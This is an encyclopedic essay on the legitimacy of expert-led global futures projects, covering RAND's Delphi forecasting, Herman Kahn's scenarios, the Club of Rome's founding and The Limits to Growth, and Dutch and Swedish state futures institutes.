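# Expert-led global futures projects since the Club of Rome and the disputes over their legitimacy

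## Global futures projects and the tests of legitimacy

A global futures project is an organised attempt by a small group to describe the long-term future of the whole world and to use that description to influence decisions. Research institutes, United Nations commissions, foundations and private associations have run such projects since the 1950s. They have written about nuclear war, population, raw materials, pollution, economic development and, more recently, artificial intelligence. People dispute whether the descriptions are right and whether a few experts, whom the public did not choose, have the right to tell everyone else how to prepare for the future.

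The best-known case is the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The Club, a private association that chose its own members, up to a limit of 100, invited a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to build a computer model of the world, and the Volkswagen Foundation paid for the work. The researchers tracked population, agricultural production, industrial output, non-renewable resources and pollution. They concluded that the earth probably could not support the then-current rates of economic and population growth much beyond 2100, even with advanced technology. In a statement in the same book, the Executive Committee of the Club of Rome (1972) wrote that any planned transition to a lasting "state of equilibrium" would require a basic change of values and goals at the individual, national and world levels.

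Many readers took *The Limits to Growth* as a demand by a few well-placed people that the whole world stop growing. Economists attacked the book, and some people in poorer countries saw it as a selfish proposal from the rich ones. The Club of Rome's members replied in *The New Threshold*, a 1973 note, that the book was a report to the Club and not by it, and that they did not advocate zero growth. But in the same note they called change "necessary and indeed inevitable", and it was not obvious what authority some eighty-five people had to say so on behalf of several billion others.

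### Which projects count

A global futures project is the work of a limited group, covers the whole world and seeks to influence decisions. This excludes election campaigns, mass movements, national economic plans, and novels that imagine the year 2100 without aiming to change government policy. The wish to influence decisions matters most for the dispute. The historian Elke Seefried, in *Shaping Tomorrow's World*, writes that the futures researchers of the 1960s and 1970s wanted to change the present as well as imagine the future. She quotes Olaf Helmer, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank that grew up around military planning. Helmer wrote in 1967 of "a multitude of possible futures", whose probabilities researchers could estimate and, to some extent, manipulate.

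The main projects and bodies of work at issue are these:

- 1964: Helmer and his RAND colleague Theodore Gordon proposed to forecast social, technological and cultural change over the "long range", until then mainly a military concern, as Andersson and Keizer (2014) recount in *Governing the future*.
- 1967: Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had left RAND, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book of scenarios for the rest of the century.
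- 1972: The MIT group published *The Limits to Growth*.
- 1976: Researchers at the Fundación Bariloche in Argentina published the Latin American World Model, an answer to the MIT study from the standpoint of poorer countries.
- 1987: A United Nations commission under the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland published *Our Common Future*, after public hearings in several parts of the world.
- 1992: Governments at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro adopted Agenda 21, a non-binding plan for sustainable development.
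- 2020: The World Economic Forum launched the Great Reset, a programme for rebuilding economies after the Covid-19 pandemic.
- 2020 and 2022: Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* brought to a wide public the ideas of longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.
- 2025: Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress in artificial intelligence.

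### Mandate, procedure, performance and acceptance

People who call an expert group that runs a global futures project illegitimate may mean that nobody appointed it, that it worked in secret, or that it was wrong. Political scientists have developed terms for these complaints, mostly in writing about governments and the European Union.

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) starts from Abraham Lincoln's formula of government of the people, by the people and for the people. Government by the people means that binding decisions should come from the authentic preferences of those they bind, which Scharpf calls input-oriented legitimacy. Government for the people means that decisions should serve the common interest, which he calls output-oriented legitimacy. The two can be in tension, because requiring everyone's consent gives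 a decision strong input-oriented legitimacy but may prevent any effective decision where interests conflict.

In a futures project, input legitimacy corresponds to the group's *mandate* (who authorised its work and to whom it answers), and output legitimacy corresponds to its *performance* (whether its analysis proves right and its advice does good).

Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, argued that this pair left out what happens in between. Systems theorists had pictured a political system as a box that takes in citizens' demands and gives out decisions. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) used the term "throughput legitimacy" for the quality of the work inside the box. She also added government "with" the people, meaning consultation with organised interests, to Lincoln's list. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing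 throughput legitimacy*, judge that quality by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. In a futures project, this quality is its *procedure*, meaning how openly, fairly and accountably the group works. The MIT group improved its procedure when it issued a technical report with the assumptions behind its model, but doing so did not give the group a mandate or make the assumptions more accurate.

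Accountability appears to belong under both mandate and procedure, but for practical purposes it can be divided between them. Mandate covers who can appoint, instruct or dismiss a group, while procedure covers whether the group explains its choices to outsiders and takes their questions while it works.

Scholars often allow input and output to make up for each other, so that good results excuse a lack of participation, or popular approval excuses poor results. Schmidt and Wood hold that good procedure cannot replace participation or results, although bad procedure can discredit both. If they are right, a private group without a mandate has to base its claim to legitimacy mainly on its results.

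These ideas apply only partly to futures projects. Scharpf asked what could create a moral duty to obey governments, which tax people and can coerce them, but nobody has a duty to obey the Club of Rome. Anyone may publish a warning, so lacking a mandate is a minor fault in a group that only publishes. The fault becomes more serious as governments build the group's conclusions into laws and budgets that bind people.

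It is also unclear who "the people" are. Scharpf argues that majority rule depends on a population with enough common identity for the minority to trust the majority to consider its welfare. He also shows how a decision can affect people outside the population that approved it. For example, the German central bank could cause unemployment in France when it set interest rates, though French voters had no say. Advice on how the whole world should develop raises that problem in every country at once, and there is no world electorate to consult.

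*Acceptance* means that people regard a body as entitled to its role, whether or not it is. Scharpf (2007), in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy*, separates the normative study of legitimacy, which examines arguments for an obligation to comply, from the empirical study, which examines whether people comply because they believe they ought to. He warns that the second is hard to measure, because what people tell pollsters about their trust in institutions is only loosely connected with what they do, and people who obey may simply fear punishment. Nobody has to obey a futures project, so the evidence for its acceptance has to come from book sales, protests and invitations from ministers. A best-selling forecast can still be wrong, and the public may reject a body that has a lawful mandate, careful procedure and sound advice.

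An expert body can pass one test of legitimacy and fall short on another, as the Dutch Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) did. The government installed this official council of experts in November 1972, and parliament gave it a basis in law in 1976, so its mandate was about as firm as an advisory body can have. In 1973 the Council began a study that was to predict the future of Dutch society as a whole from sixteen studies of separate fields. The researchers could not combine these into one picture, and downgraded the project from an "integral" to a "general" study. They also gave up alternative scenarios in favour of a "surprise free" method, which extended existing trends. The chairman admitted to the prime minister, "We are not capable of doing it differently."

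The finished study offered two economic paths, one with growth of about 3% a year and one in which growth fell gradually to zero by 2000. Prime Minister Joop den Uyl complained that the Council had ignored every possible social reaction and political change. According to Andersson and Keizer, people inside and outside the Council considered the study a failure. It failed on performance because it gave the government no long-term policy advice that it could use. Accuracy cannot have been the reason, since people judged the study a failure long before 2000.

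### What the long term changes

Much of the dispute over performance depends on the difference between a forecast and a scenario. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a scenario describes what follows from stated assumptions. If a planner forecasts that a city will have two million inhabitants in 2050, a count that year can prove her wrong. But if she writes that the city would reach that number if births and migration continued at today's rates, a different count refutes her only if the rates did continue. Critics of a scenario therefore have to examine whether its conclusions follow from its assumptions and whether those assumptions deserved attention.

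The French writer Bertrand de Jouvenel supported this way of thinking around 1960 with his word "futuribles", meaning future states that now seem possible. The Club of Rome relied on the same distinction in defending the MIT study. Its members wrote that the researchers had shown the consequences of continuing with present policies, and had done so in order that the projected future "shall never materialise". The members also denied that the study was a "scenario for the future", but they evidently used "scenario" to mean what is here called a forecast.

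The projects' long time horizons make each test harder to apply. People not yet born cannot appoint a commission, instruct it or dismiss it. A group can claim to act on their behalf, but it then relies on its own judgment of what they will want, which they cannot correct.

Evidence of performance also comes late. The MIT researchers wrote about a period that runs past 2100. The Club of Rome's *A seed planted for the planet* (2026) records that Aurelio Peccei, the Italian industrialist who co-founded the Club, died in 1984. Officials in 1972 had to decide what to make of the book without waiting for the outcome. If people heed a warning, they may prevent the predicted outcome, so a successful warning and a mistaken one can look alike afterwards.

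Procedure is therefore the only one of the three tests on which readers can gather good evidence as soon as a report is published. They can see whether the group has disclosed its assumptions and whom it consulted. But if Schmidt and Wood are right that procedure cannot stand in for the other two tests, a group that can show only good procedure is in a weak position to ask the world for large sacrifices.

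### Two futures institutes inside the state

Sweden and the Netherlands tried in the 1970s to deal with these problems by bringing the study of the future into government, each through an institute. Andersson and Keizer tell both histories from the archives. The institutes worked mainly on their own countries, so neither was a global futures project. They are a useful comparison because each had the backing of an elected government, which a global project lacks.

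In both countries, experts made the first proposal and other people protested. In the Netherlands, the sociologist Evert Willem Hofstee and a circle of senior civil servants proposed a powerful planning council with members chosen for scientific excellence. The committee that prepared the proposal worked mostly in private. Working Group 2000, a movement with roots in the churches and the New Left, denounced the result as a "pact" between policy-makers and scientists over the future. The government judged the plan too far-reaching, and the more modest WRR took its place.

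The Dutch compromise consisted largely of rules about the Council's relationship to government and parliament. By law, the Council was to supply "information", a word chosen over "advice" for fear of rule by experts. Ministers had to respond to its reports within three months. Its members served for five years, longer than the four-year election cycle, so that a new government could not simply replace them. Working Group 2000 had wanted the Council to serve parliament instead of the government. Parliament gained the right to call meetings with the Council's members but has not used it very often. The wider public gained little, and complaints about technocracy recurred.

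The Swedes paid more attention to what the study of the future was for. In 1967 the Academy of Engineering Sciences proposed a government institute for technological forecasting, and the Swedish Left objected fiercely. A working group under Alva Myrdal, a Social Democratic politician who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, then studied the question for Prime Minister Olof Palme. Its members rejected government by "future dictators", denied that science was neutral, and argued that those who produce images of the future hold power over it. So they wanted researchers to offer several possible futures for the public to choose from, include the hopes of groups with little influence, and look after the interests of coming generations. The group sent its report to trade unions, research institutions and civil society organisations, and there were public seminars and hearings. The Secretariat for Futures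 Studies started work on 1 February 1973 as part of the Council of Ministers.

The Secretariat's most important work included *Solar vs Nuclear*, a 1978 study of energy policy. Its researchers compared a future built on renewable energy with one built on nuclear power, and described what each would mean for Sweden's dependence on other countries, for the technologies it could not later abandon and for society in the long run. They left the choice to the public. The book sold 25,000 copies and helped prepare the ground for the 1980 advisory referendum on nuclear power.

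The question of mandate remained unsettled. The Liberal Party found it unacceptable that a Social Democratic government had set up an agency within itself to spread what the Liberals saw as socialist futures. In 1975 the Secretariat had to include a parliamentary representative. A new government moved it under a research agency in 1979, and in 1985 it became an independent institute, well removed from the cabinet.

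Andersson and Keizer connect the Dutch failure and the Swedish success with public participation. Their evidence is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. The Swedes never tried to predict, so they could not fail at it as the Dutch did. The Swedish Secretariat's open procedures also did not keep it close to power, and the Dutch WRR survived by abandoning futures studies for ordinary policy advice.

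No single government can appoint or reassign the experts on global projects. People who argue about the legitimacy of these projects hold six main positions. Defenders of technical expertise say a group's authority comes from its methods. Others defend private warnings by people independent of governments. Critics of hidden values object to political judgments inside models that look neutral, while critics from poorer countries object that experts from rich ones have defined the world's problem. Advocates of public participation want hearings and consultation before anyone speaks for humanity. Defenders of national sovereignty believe such decisions belong to states that answer to their own citizens.

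## The case for technical forecasting: RAND, Delphi and Herman Kahn

The claim that a group's authority can come from its methods took shape at RAND. RAND began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became a separate non-profit corporation in 1948, with the Air Force as its main client. Its mathematicians, physicists and economists studied bombers, missiles and, soon, how a nuclear war might begin and end. They were unelected, but argued that they should be heard because they had ways of thinking about these problems that officers and politicians lacked.

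### Advice on a war nobody had fought

The argument for RAND starts from the novelty of nuclear weapons. A general in 1955 could draw on long experience of infantry and air campaigns, but no two countries had ever fought each other with nuclear weapons. He had no records showing how many missiles would survive a surprise attack, or whether a threat would frighten an enemy or provoke him. Officials still had to buy weapons, choose bases and decide whether to build shelters. Each choice depended on assumptions about a future war, which were hard to check unless someone wrote them down.

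*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) gave this argument a general form. Governments already plan ten to fifty years ahead when they rebuild cities or order weapons, but no tested theory covers such periods, so planners rely on intuition. Gordon and Helmer concluded that somebody should at least collect the intuitions of recognised experts systematically, because the decisions were so large that even a slight gain in reliability over casual guesses would be worth having. This modest argument holds even though most long-range forecasts are poor, as long as experts guess better than other people.

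RAND's founders also wanted advice from outside the chain of command. According to RAND's (1996) history of its work for the Air Force, they gave the staff ready access to decision-makers, protected the research from the doctrine of the armed services and let RAND choose its own subjects as far as possible. A RAND analyst could report that the Air Force's favourite bomber was too vulnerable with less risk to his career than an officer would face. But the Air Force still funded RAND and was itself under elected civilians, so RAND had a mandate of a kind to advise on war. It had no such mandate to advise the world on population or the future of work, which its forecasters soon took up.

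Helmer, listed in RAND's catalogue as Helmer-Hirschberg, also developed a theory of expert judgment with the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. In *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher (1960) write that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure in the exact sciences. An astronomer, for example, uses the same laws to explain the last eclipse and predict the next one. In the inexact sciences, which include medicine, engineering and most of the social sciences, explanation and prediction can differ in structure. A doctor may correctly predict that a patient will recover without being able to derive this from any law. Aligica and Herritt (2009), in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, add that Helmer thought local, personal and tacit knowledge crucial to foresight. Tacit knowledge is what an expert knows but cannot fully state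 as a rule, so a forecaster has to draw it out by questioning the expert.

The comparison with medicine also exposes a weak point, because doctors can see which patients recover and correct their judgment, while people who forecast events fifty years away get almost no such feedback. It is unclear what would make them experts on those events.

### How a Delphi study works

RAND researchers devised the Delphi method around 1950 to collect expert judgment without holding a meeting. In a meeting, the most senior or most talkative person may carry the day, and people dislike abandoning in public an opinion they have just defended. As Rowe (2001) explains in a review written with George Wright, the designers wanted to keep what a group is good for, such as its wider knowledge, and avoid these faults. A typical study goes as follows:

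1. The organisers choose a panel of experts and send each of them a questionnaire. The experts do not meet, and nobody on the panel learns who gave which answer.
2. Each expert gives an estimate, for example the year by which an event has an even chance of having happened.
3. The organisers find the median, which is the middle answer, and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. The middle half of the panel lies between the quartiles.
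4. They report these figures to the panel and ask people with answers far from the middle to give their reasons.
5. They circulate the reasons without names, and everyone answers again. The organisers may repeat this for several rounds and then publish the final median and quartiles.

The answers usually converge. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported pronounced convergence in most of RAND's trials. This proves little, as an invented example shows. Suppose five experts estimate when a new kind of drug will be in general use. The table gives their first answers and two possible second rounds.

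| Round | Five answers | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1974, 1980, 1990, 2010, 2040 | 1990 | 1980 to 2010 |
| Second, after an argument | 1974, 1995, 2000, 2010, 2040 | 2000 | 1995 to 2010 |
| Second, after pressure to agree | 1982, 1985, 1990, 2000, 2015 | 1990 | 1985 to 2000 |

In the first version of the second round, the expert who said 2040 explains that safety trials will take decades. This convinces the two who said 1980 and 1990, and the median shifts to a date ten years later. In the other version, nobody has heard a good argument, and each expert moves halfway towards the median. The middle half of the estimates shrinks from thirty years to fifteen in both versions, so a narrower range cannot show that a panel has learned anything.

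### The study of 1964

Gordon and Helmer ran the best-known early Delphi study on the long-term future. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Each panel went through four rounds, about two months apart, with an average of 14.5 replies per round.

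Gordon and Helmer used the answers to describe the world of 1984. It would have 4.3 billion people, automatic translating machines and a permanent base on the moon. By 2000 there would be 5.1 billion people, large-scale ocean farming and controlled thermonuclear power, and astronauts would have landed on Mars. The war panel's median estimate of the chance of another major war within ten years was 10%. The panel thought such a war far more likely to grow out of a political crisis or a smaller war than to begin with a surprise attack.

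The science panel's forecasts about personality-changing drugs show how the method worked and how hard its results are to interpret. The experts estimated when such drugs would be widely used and socially accepted. Their first median estimate was 2050, which fell to 2000 in the next round and 1983 in the last. Before the last round, they read a minority's argument for a later date, which was that research had barely begun and public hostility would cause delays. The median still moved earlier, so the experts were clearly not just adopting the figure they were shown. But Gordon and Helmer, who had reworded the question between rounds, said the cause of the shift was uncertain. The panel's membership had also changed.

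On the repeated questions, the gap between the quartiles typically narrowed to about five-eighths of its original size. The experts still disagreed more about events further in the future. When the median date was *x* years ahead, the middle half of the answers ran on average from 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years ahead. For a median date of 2000, the middle half therefore ran from about 1988 to 2024.

The choice of experts also mattered. Of the 82 respondents, 42 were RAND staff or consultants, and six of the others were Europeans. The war panel proposed 42 measures for reducing the risk of war. Its members rated a build-up of Western conventional forces among the most desirable and unilateral American disarmament among the least, an order that other people at the time would have reversed. Jenny Andersson, who studied the Swedish and Dutch institutes with Keizer, argued in the newsletter *economic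 sociology* (2019) that RAND's forecasters gave clear priority to their own visions of the world after the Cold War. The war panel's ratings fit her description. Anonymity kept any one member from dominating the others, but opinions that nobody on the panel held were still missing.

### Kahn's scenarios

Herman Kahn, a physicist by training, relied more on imagination than on questionnaires. He wrote scenarios, by which he meant invented sequences of events leading step by step from the present to a future situation. A scenario might begin with a dispute over Berlin and follow each government's moves towards war. At every step the reader could ask what else the actors might have done. Kahn wanted officials to notice decisions they would otherwise first face in a crisis.

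In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he applied this to the worst case, nuclear war. Kahn argued that the possible outcomes differed greatly and that preparation could affect which one a country got, whereas many people assumed that such a war would end civilisation, making it pointless to plan for the aftermath. One of his tables ran from two million American dead, with economic recovery in one year, to 160 million dead and recovery in a hundred years. He called these states "tragic but distinguishable". If they were, a government that could save tens of millions of lives with shelters and evacuation plans had a duty to consider doing so. He also thought a threat to fight would deter an enemy only if the country making it had some prospect of surviving.

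Kahn's reasoning here is strong, but his numbers are much weaker. Two million deaths would be better than 160 million, but it does not follow that anyone could estimate how long a country would take to recover from either. No one had observed an industrial economy after such an attack, so the recovery times were guesses, though the neat figures in the table could make them look like measurements.

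In 1961 Kahn left RAND and helped to found the Hudson Institute near New York, where he turned from studying war to studying the future more broadly. He and Anthony Wiener prepared much of *The Year 2000* (1967) for the Commission on the Year 2000, a group of scholars under the sociologist Daniel Bell. They used long-running trends, such as the growth of scientific knowledge, industry and cities, to make a "surprise-free" projection, a method that the Dutch Council's researchers also used a few years later. They then described variations on this "standard world" in which countries became more integrated, more inward-looking or more disordered. They warned that a future without surprises would itself be very surprising. The book also listed a hundred likely technical innovations, and *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) is one of the later attempts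 to score them.

The Hudson Institute sold this kind of work under contract. For example, Wiener led a study for the American space agency NASA that Friedman, Overholt and colleagues (1975) published as *Domestic and World Trends (1980-2000) Affecting the Future of Aviation*. A client like NASA can judge whether the advice is useful and stop paying if it is not, but the public had no similar control over a book about everyone's future.

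### Surrender and mass murder

Some people objected to the strategists even asking their questions. In August 1958 newspapers reported that the American government had paid for studies of how the United States might surrender. The reports concerned *Strategic Surrender*, a book by Paul Kecskemeti of RAND, which mainly examined how countries surrendered in the Second World War. The Senate voted 88 to 2 to forbid the use of public money for studies of American surrender.

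RAND's defenders could fairly answer that the senators had misunderstood the book, and that banning the study of defeat does not make defeat less likely. A government that wants an enemy to surrender also needs to know how wars end. But the vote was a lawful use of the mandate that RAND's own position depended on. Elected representatives had funded the research, so they could refuse to fund particular subjects, even for bad reasons, and RAND was free to choose its subjects only as long as they allowed it.

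James Newman, a writer on mathematics, objected to *On Thermonuclear War* on moral grounds in a 1961 review in *Scientific American*. He called the book "a moral tract on mass murder" and pretended to doubt that someone like Kahn could exist. He worried that calm discussion of tens of millions of deaths makes them seem acceptable. Leaders who believe that their country can recover from a nuclear war may be more willing to risk starting one.

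Kahn answered in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) by comparing his critics to respectable Victorians who would not discuss forced prostitution and so let it continue. He argued that refusing to think about nuclear war leaves the decisions to people who have thought about it badly or in secret. His argument answers the complaint that the subject is indecent but does not fully answer Newman, because neither man had evidence on whether books like Kahn's make leaders more careful or more reckless.

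### Does agreement mean knowledge?

The most thorough attack on Delphi came from inside RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) reviewed about 150 studies and advised governments and companies to stop using the method in its usual form until someone had validated it. By then researchers in many countries had published hundreds of Delphi studies, but he had found almost no serious criticism of the technique.

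Sackman first compared experts with other people. In his classes, graduate students ranked the scientific and automation events from Gordon and Helmer's study in the order they expected them. Their rankings typically had a correlation of about 0.70 with those of the original panels, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The comparison was informal, and the students had an advantage because they answered about six years later. But Sackman found similar results elsewhere, including in a Canadian study of communications in the home, where 25 housewives and 26 experts gave remarkably similar answers. If specialists forecast social change no better than other informed people, Gordon and Helmer's argument is much weaker, and the same doubt applies to surveys of AI researchers.

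However, similar answers do not show that the two groups were equally accurate, since both could have been wrong. Experiments with known outcomes are better evidence, and Sackman found that expertise made little or no difference to accuracy in them. But many of these experiments used general-knowledge questions or forecasts of economic figures a few months ahead, so they are weaker evidence of how well an engineer can estimate when a particular machine will work.

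Sackman's second charge was that Delphi panels reach agreement by conforming. He cited a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who put people in a dark room with a fixed point of light that appeared to move. People who were alone in the room gave different estimates of how far it moved, but their estimates soon converged when they heard one another's answers. Sackman thought that Delphi panelists treat the median in much the same way, as the "correct" answer to a question too vague to have one. Dalkey had found that panels converged just as well when they saw only the statistics, without reasons, which is what one would expect if conformity produced most of the agreement.

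Vague questions and hasty answers made this worse. Sackman timed himself as a member of one panel and took 65 minutes to answer 207 questions, about 19 seconds each. He also complained that nobody was responsible for the result, because the organiser only reports what the panel thinks, the members are anonymous, and the client can blame the experts.

Gordon and Helmer had anticipated several of these points. They admitted that many of their questions were ambiguous and that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions. Their main reply was that experts in a committee also give hasty answers and defer to the majority, and do so in front of their superiors, while an anonymous summary puts milder pressure on them. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, offers another defence, that people should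 judge a forecast by how well it separates genuine from avoidable uncertainty, a standard by which a wide range of answers is useful.

The experiments that Sackman reviewed do not settle whether Delphi works better than group discussion. In one, Delphi groups forecast economic indicators better than discussion groups did, though the discussion groups had no leaders and had to follow an awkward timetable. In another, people who met face to face made much better estimates for a software project than Delphi groups did. Sackman wrote that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. His case against treating consensus as evidence is much stronger than his case for abandoning the method. Few people did abandon it, and Khodyakov (2023) still describes Delphi as best practice for putting numbers on group judgment, often where no empirical evidence exists.

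### Futures for the public

A rival group of futurists thought better questionnaires would not solve the problem. Robert Jungk, a journalist who had written a history of the atomic scientists, complained that a tiny elite was colonising the future. He and the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung worked through Mankind 2000, an international network that held a congress in Oslo in 1967. In 1973 futurists from several countries founded the World Futures Studies Federation, which gave this opposition a permanent organisation. Seefried calls Jungk's approach "critical-emancipatory" and contrasts it with the "empirical-positivistic" style of Helmer and Kahn.

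Andersson's *The Future of the World* describes the dispute as one between futurists who wanted a closed science of limited probabilities and challengers who saw the future as open. If the future is open, a forecast can help bring about what it describes. For example, a government may build many nuclear power stations because forecasters expected the country to need them. Gordon and Helmer denied that their published answers could affect history in this way. Andersson thinks futurists came to regard the effect as an advantage, because they could use an image of the future to shape what people did. On her account, the public has reason to ask who chose the image and whom the forecaster answers to.

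Jungk's practical answer was the future workshop, a meeting of people who would be affected by a decision. They first list what is wrong with their situation, then freely imagine what they would like instead, and then identify which of these ideas they could carry out. The participants decide what they want before any expert tells them what is likely, which reverses the order of a Delphi study.

This lets ordinary people take part in the work, which RAND never did, but it does not give the organisers a mandate to speak for everyone else. The Federation was also a body of specialists, and Andersson's chapter on it describes its work as "counter expertise". It is also much easier to hold a workshop for the residents of a district that a city wants to rebuild than for everyone a nuclear war would affect.

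## The case for a private group of experts: the Club of Rome

The Club of Rome's founders thought humanity was running out of time, and that a small private group with good connections could raise the alarm sooner than any official body. They did not try to consult everyone whom a world crisis might affect. They asked to be listened to mainly because they were independent of governments, whereas RAND's forecasters did so because of their methods.

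### The founders' argument

Aurelio Peccei worked for Fiat and headed the consulting firm Italconsult. He fought in the Italian resistance during the Second World War and survived prison and torture. In the 1960s he lectured in many countries on population growth, shortages of food, materials and energy, environmental damage, and the gap between rich and poor nations. In *The Chasm Ahead* (1969) he called these together "a tidal wave of global problems". Rennie Whitehead, a science adviser to the Canadian government who joined the Club in 1970, knew him well. Whitehead wrote in *Memoirs of a Boffin* (1995) that Peccei meant the book to make governments act, although Peccei doubted that political leaders could deal with problems that crossed their borders and outlasted their terms.

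The Club of Rome's members gave a fuller version of the argument in their 1973 note. Pollution, inflation, crowded cities and poverty acted on one another, they wrote, so a government that treated one alone might make the others worse. They called this the "problematique". No country could escape it alone, because each depended on others for energy, food and markets. Each ministry handled one subject, while the problems cut across all of them. Elections every four or five years also kept parties busy with short-term issues. This had mattered less when long-term problems developed slowly, but the members thought such problems now arrived within five to ten years, under the next government. A new scientific idea took at least ten years to become a product, so a government that waited for a shortage before paying for research would get the results too late.

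The United Nations and similar bodies did cover the world, but Peccei and his co-founder Alexander King considered them too cumbersome to act in time, which left informal groups. Whitehead adds that good information alone had not been enough. In 1954 the American scientist Harrison Brown had described most of the same problems in a book that Albert Einstein endorsed, but it had little effect.

This plausibly explains why governments neglect the long term. It supports the case for somebody outside government raising the alarm, but it gives no reason to trust these particular people. Experts who never face an election can take a longer view than a minister, but voters cannot correct them when they are wrong.

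### From Buenos Aires to Bellagio

In September 1965 Peccei gave a speech to managers and bankers in Buenos Aires. *'Born in the corridors of the OECD'* (Schmelzer, 2017) traces how the text reached King, a British chemist who ran the science work of the OECD, the Paris organisation through which industrialised countries discuss economic policy. Jermen Gvishiani, a Soviet science official, read the speech and sent it to Carroll Wilson, an American on an OECD science policy committee, who passed it to King's office. King wrote to Peccei, and the two met in Paris in 1966.

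In April 1968 Peccei and King brought some thirty European scientists, economists and officials to the Accademia dei Lincei, Italy's national academy, in Rome. The Agnelli Foundation, named after Fiat's main shareholders, paid for the meeting. Erich Jantsch, an astrophysicist who worked with King, had written a background paper that proved too abstract, and the participants argued over terminology. The Club of Rome's Greek association calls the meeting a "monumental flop". Afterwards a few participants talked at Peccei's home, agreed that they did not yet understand the subject, and named themselves the Club of Rome.

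From 27 October to 2 November that year, the OECD held a symposium on long-range forecasting and planning at Bellagio in northern Italy, with help from the Rockefeller Foundation. The participants signed a declaration calling for coordinated action on global problems. According to *History of the Club of Rome* (Mbewe, Wambua and Yusuf, 2026), which misdates the meeting to June, many people regard this declaration as the Club's real intellectual beginning. Jay Forrester, an MIT professor who simulated industrial systems on computers, gave a paper at the symposium. He was therefore already in the OECD's circle two years before the Club adopted his method, which later shaped *The Limits to Growth*.

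### How independent was the Club?

Schmelzer argues that the Club originated within the OECD and took many of its early ideas from debates there. The OECD roles of the Club's early participants support his argument. King was a senior OECD official. Saburo Okita, a Japanese economist on the Club's executive committee, chaired the OECD's science policy committee, and two other early members were its vice-chairmen. Thorkil Kristensen, who had been the OECD's secretary-general until that autumn, attended a meeting of the Club's executive committee in Vienna in December 1969. While still in office that year, he had appointed ten experts to study the problems of modern societies, and according to the Wikipedia article *Club of Rome*, four of them belonged to the Club.

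But the OECD did not control what the Club's members said, and they questioned economic growth, which the OECD existed partly to promote. *Club of Rome* also recounts that this provoked hostile reactions inside the OECD, and that by 1973 the OECD was again treating environmental policy as part of policy for growth.

The Club became a non-profit association under Swiss law in January 1970. Mbewe and colleagues write that it deliberately had no legal registration, but this can be true only of the period before then. The executive committee chose new members, up to the limit of 100. Five of the committee's eight members in 1973 came from western Europe, and only one, Víctor Urquidi of Mexico, came from a developing country.

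Peccei would not let the Club handle money or employ anyone, because he did not want anyone to depend on it for a living or any donor to influence it. He did much of the secretarial work himself, and research teams found their own funds. The Volkswagen Foundation gave $200,000 for the MIT study in 1970. Eduard Pestel, a professor from Hanover who sat on both the Club's executive committee and the foundation's board, took the proposal to the foundation. The Club's members were therefore still involved in funding decisions even though the Club itself held no money, but this conflict of interest does not make the study's findings wrong.

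King recalled, in a passage that Schmelzer quotes, that for the founders "access to the decision-makers was not difficult." The Austrian chancellor gave the committee lunch in 1969, and the Swiss and Canadian governments hosted its full meetings in 1970 and 1971. In early 1970 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had Peccei and King to dinner and led a long discussion of their concerns. Whitehead worked in the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister, and had refused to join the Club because he feared a conflict of interest. He joined after Trudeau dismissed the worry. He later wrote, in *The Club of Rome and CACOR*, that these contacts made it easier to get government money for the Club's meetings and projects.

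The Club was therefore independent of any one government, but much less independent of official institutions as a whole. Its members could contradict ministers without losing their place in the Club, which was a real advantage. But they owed much of their influence to contacts who already held power, and people without such contacts had no comparable way to be heard.

### Why the Club chose a computer model

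The Club's first plan for studying the problematique was much broader than the one it carried out. Peccei asked Hasan Özbekhan, a systems analyst, to describe the world's problems as a whole. Özbekhan treated them as a single "meta-system of problems" instead of a list of separate ones.

Özbekhan presented his work to the executive committee in Vienna in December 1969. Whitehead, who attended as an observer, found the language so intricate that he could not see the work's purpose. Peccei wept when Whitehead told him afterwards that neither politicians nor the public would understand it. Özbekhan presented a revised version at the Club's annual meeting in Bern in June 1970, but some members reportedly found it too humanistic and too loosely structured. At the same meeting, Forrester offered to model the world with the method he had used on industrial problems. The executive committee visited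 MIT to learn about the method and then accepted his offer. Dennis Meadows, a 28-year-old researcher, led the modelling team.

Whitehead helped to defeat Özbekhan's proposal, so his account may be unfair to it. But the objections he records concern clarity and structure, not Özbekhan's understanding of the world. The Club needed something persuasive, and Forrester could offer numbers and graphs that the public could understand and other researchers could check.

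In return, the Club gave up much of its original subject. Its members had begun with the crisis of institutions, the alienation of the young and the loss of satisfaction in work, as well as pollution and raw materials. In 1973 they acknowledged that the MIT team had been forced to leave out social factors and the problem of values. According to the website Laetus in Praesens, Özbekhan published his own report separately in 1976, four years after the MIT study became famous.

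### The launch of *The Limits to Growth*

The Club began to publicise the study before the researchers had finished it. According to Mbewe and colleagues, briefings at the OECD, MIT and the Smithsonian Institution in Washington made it an international event before publication. The book came out in the United States on 6 March 1972, and the Club arranged for editions in some twenty languages. The Dutch queen opened an exhibition on the Club's ideas in Rotterdam. The French finance minister, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, organised an international meeting in Paris on where growth was leading.

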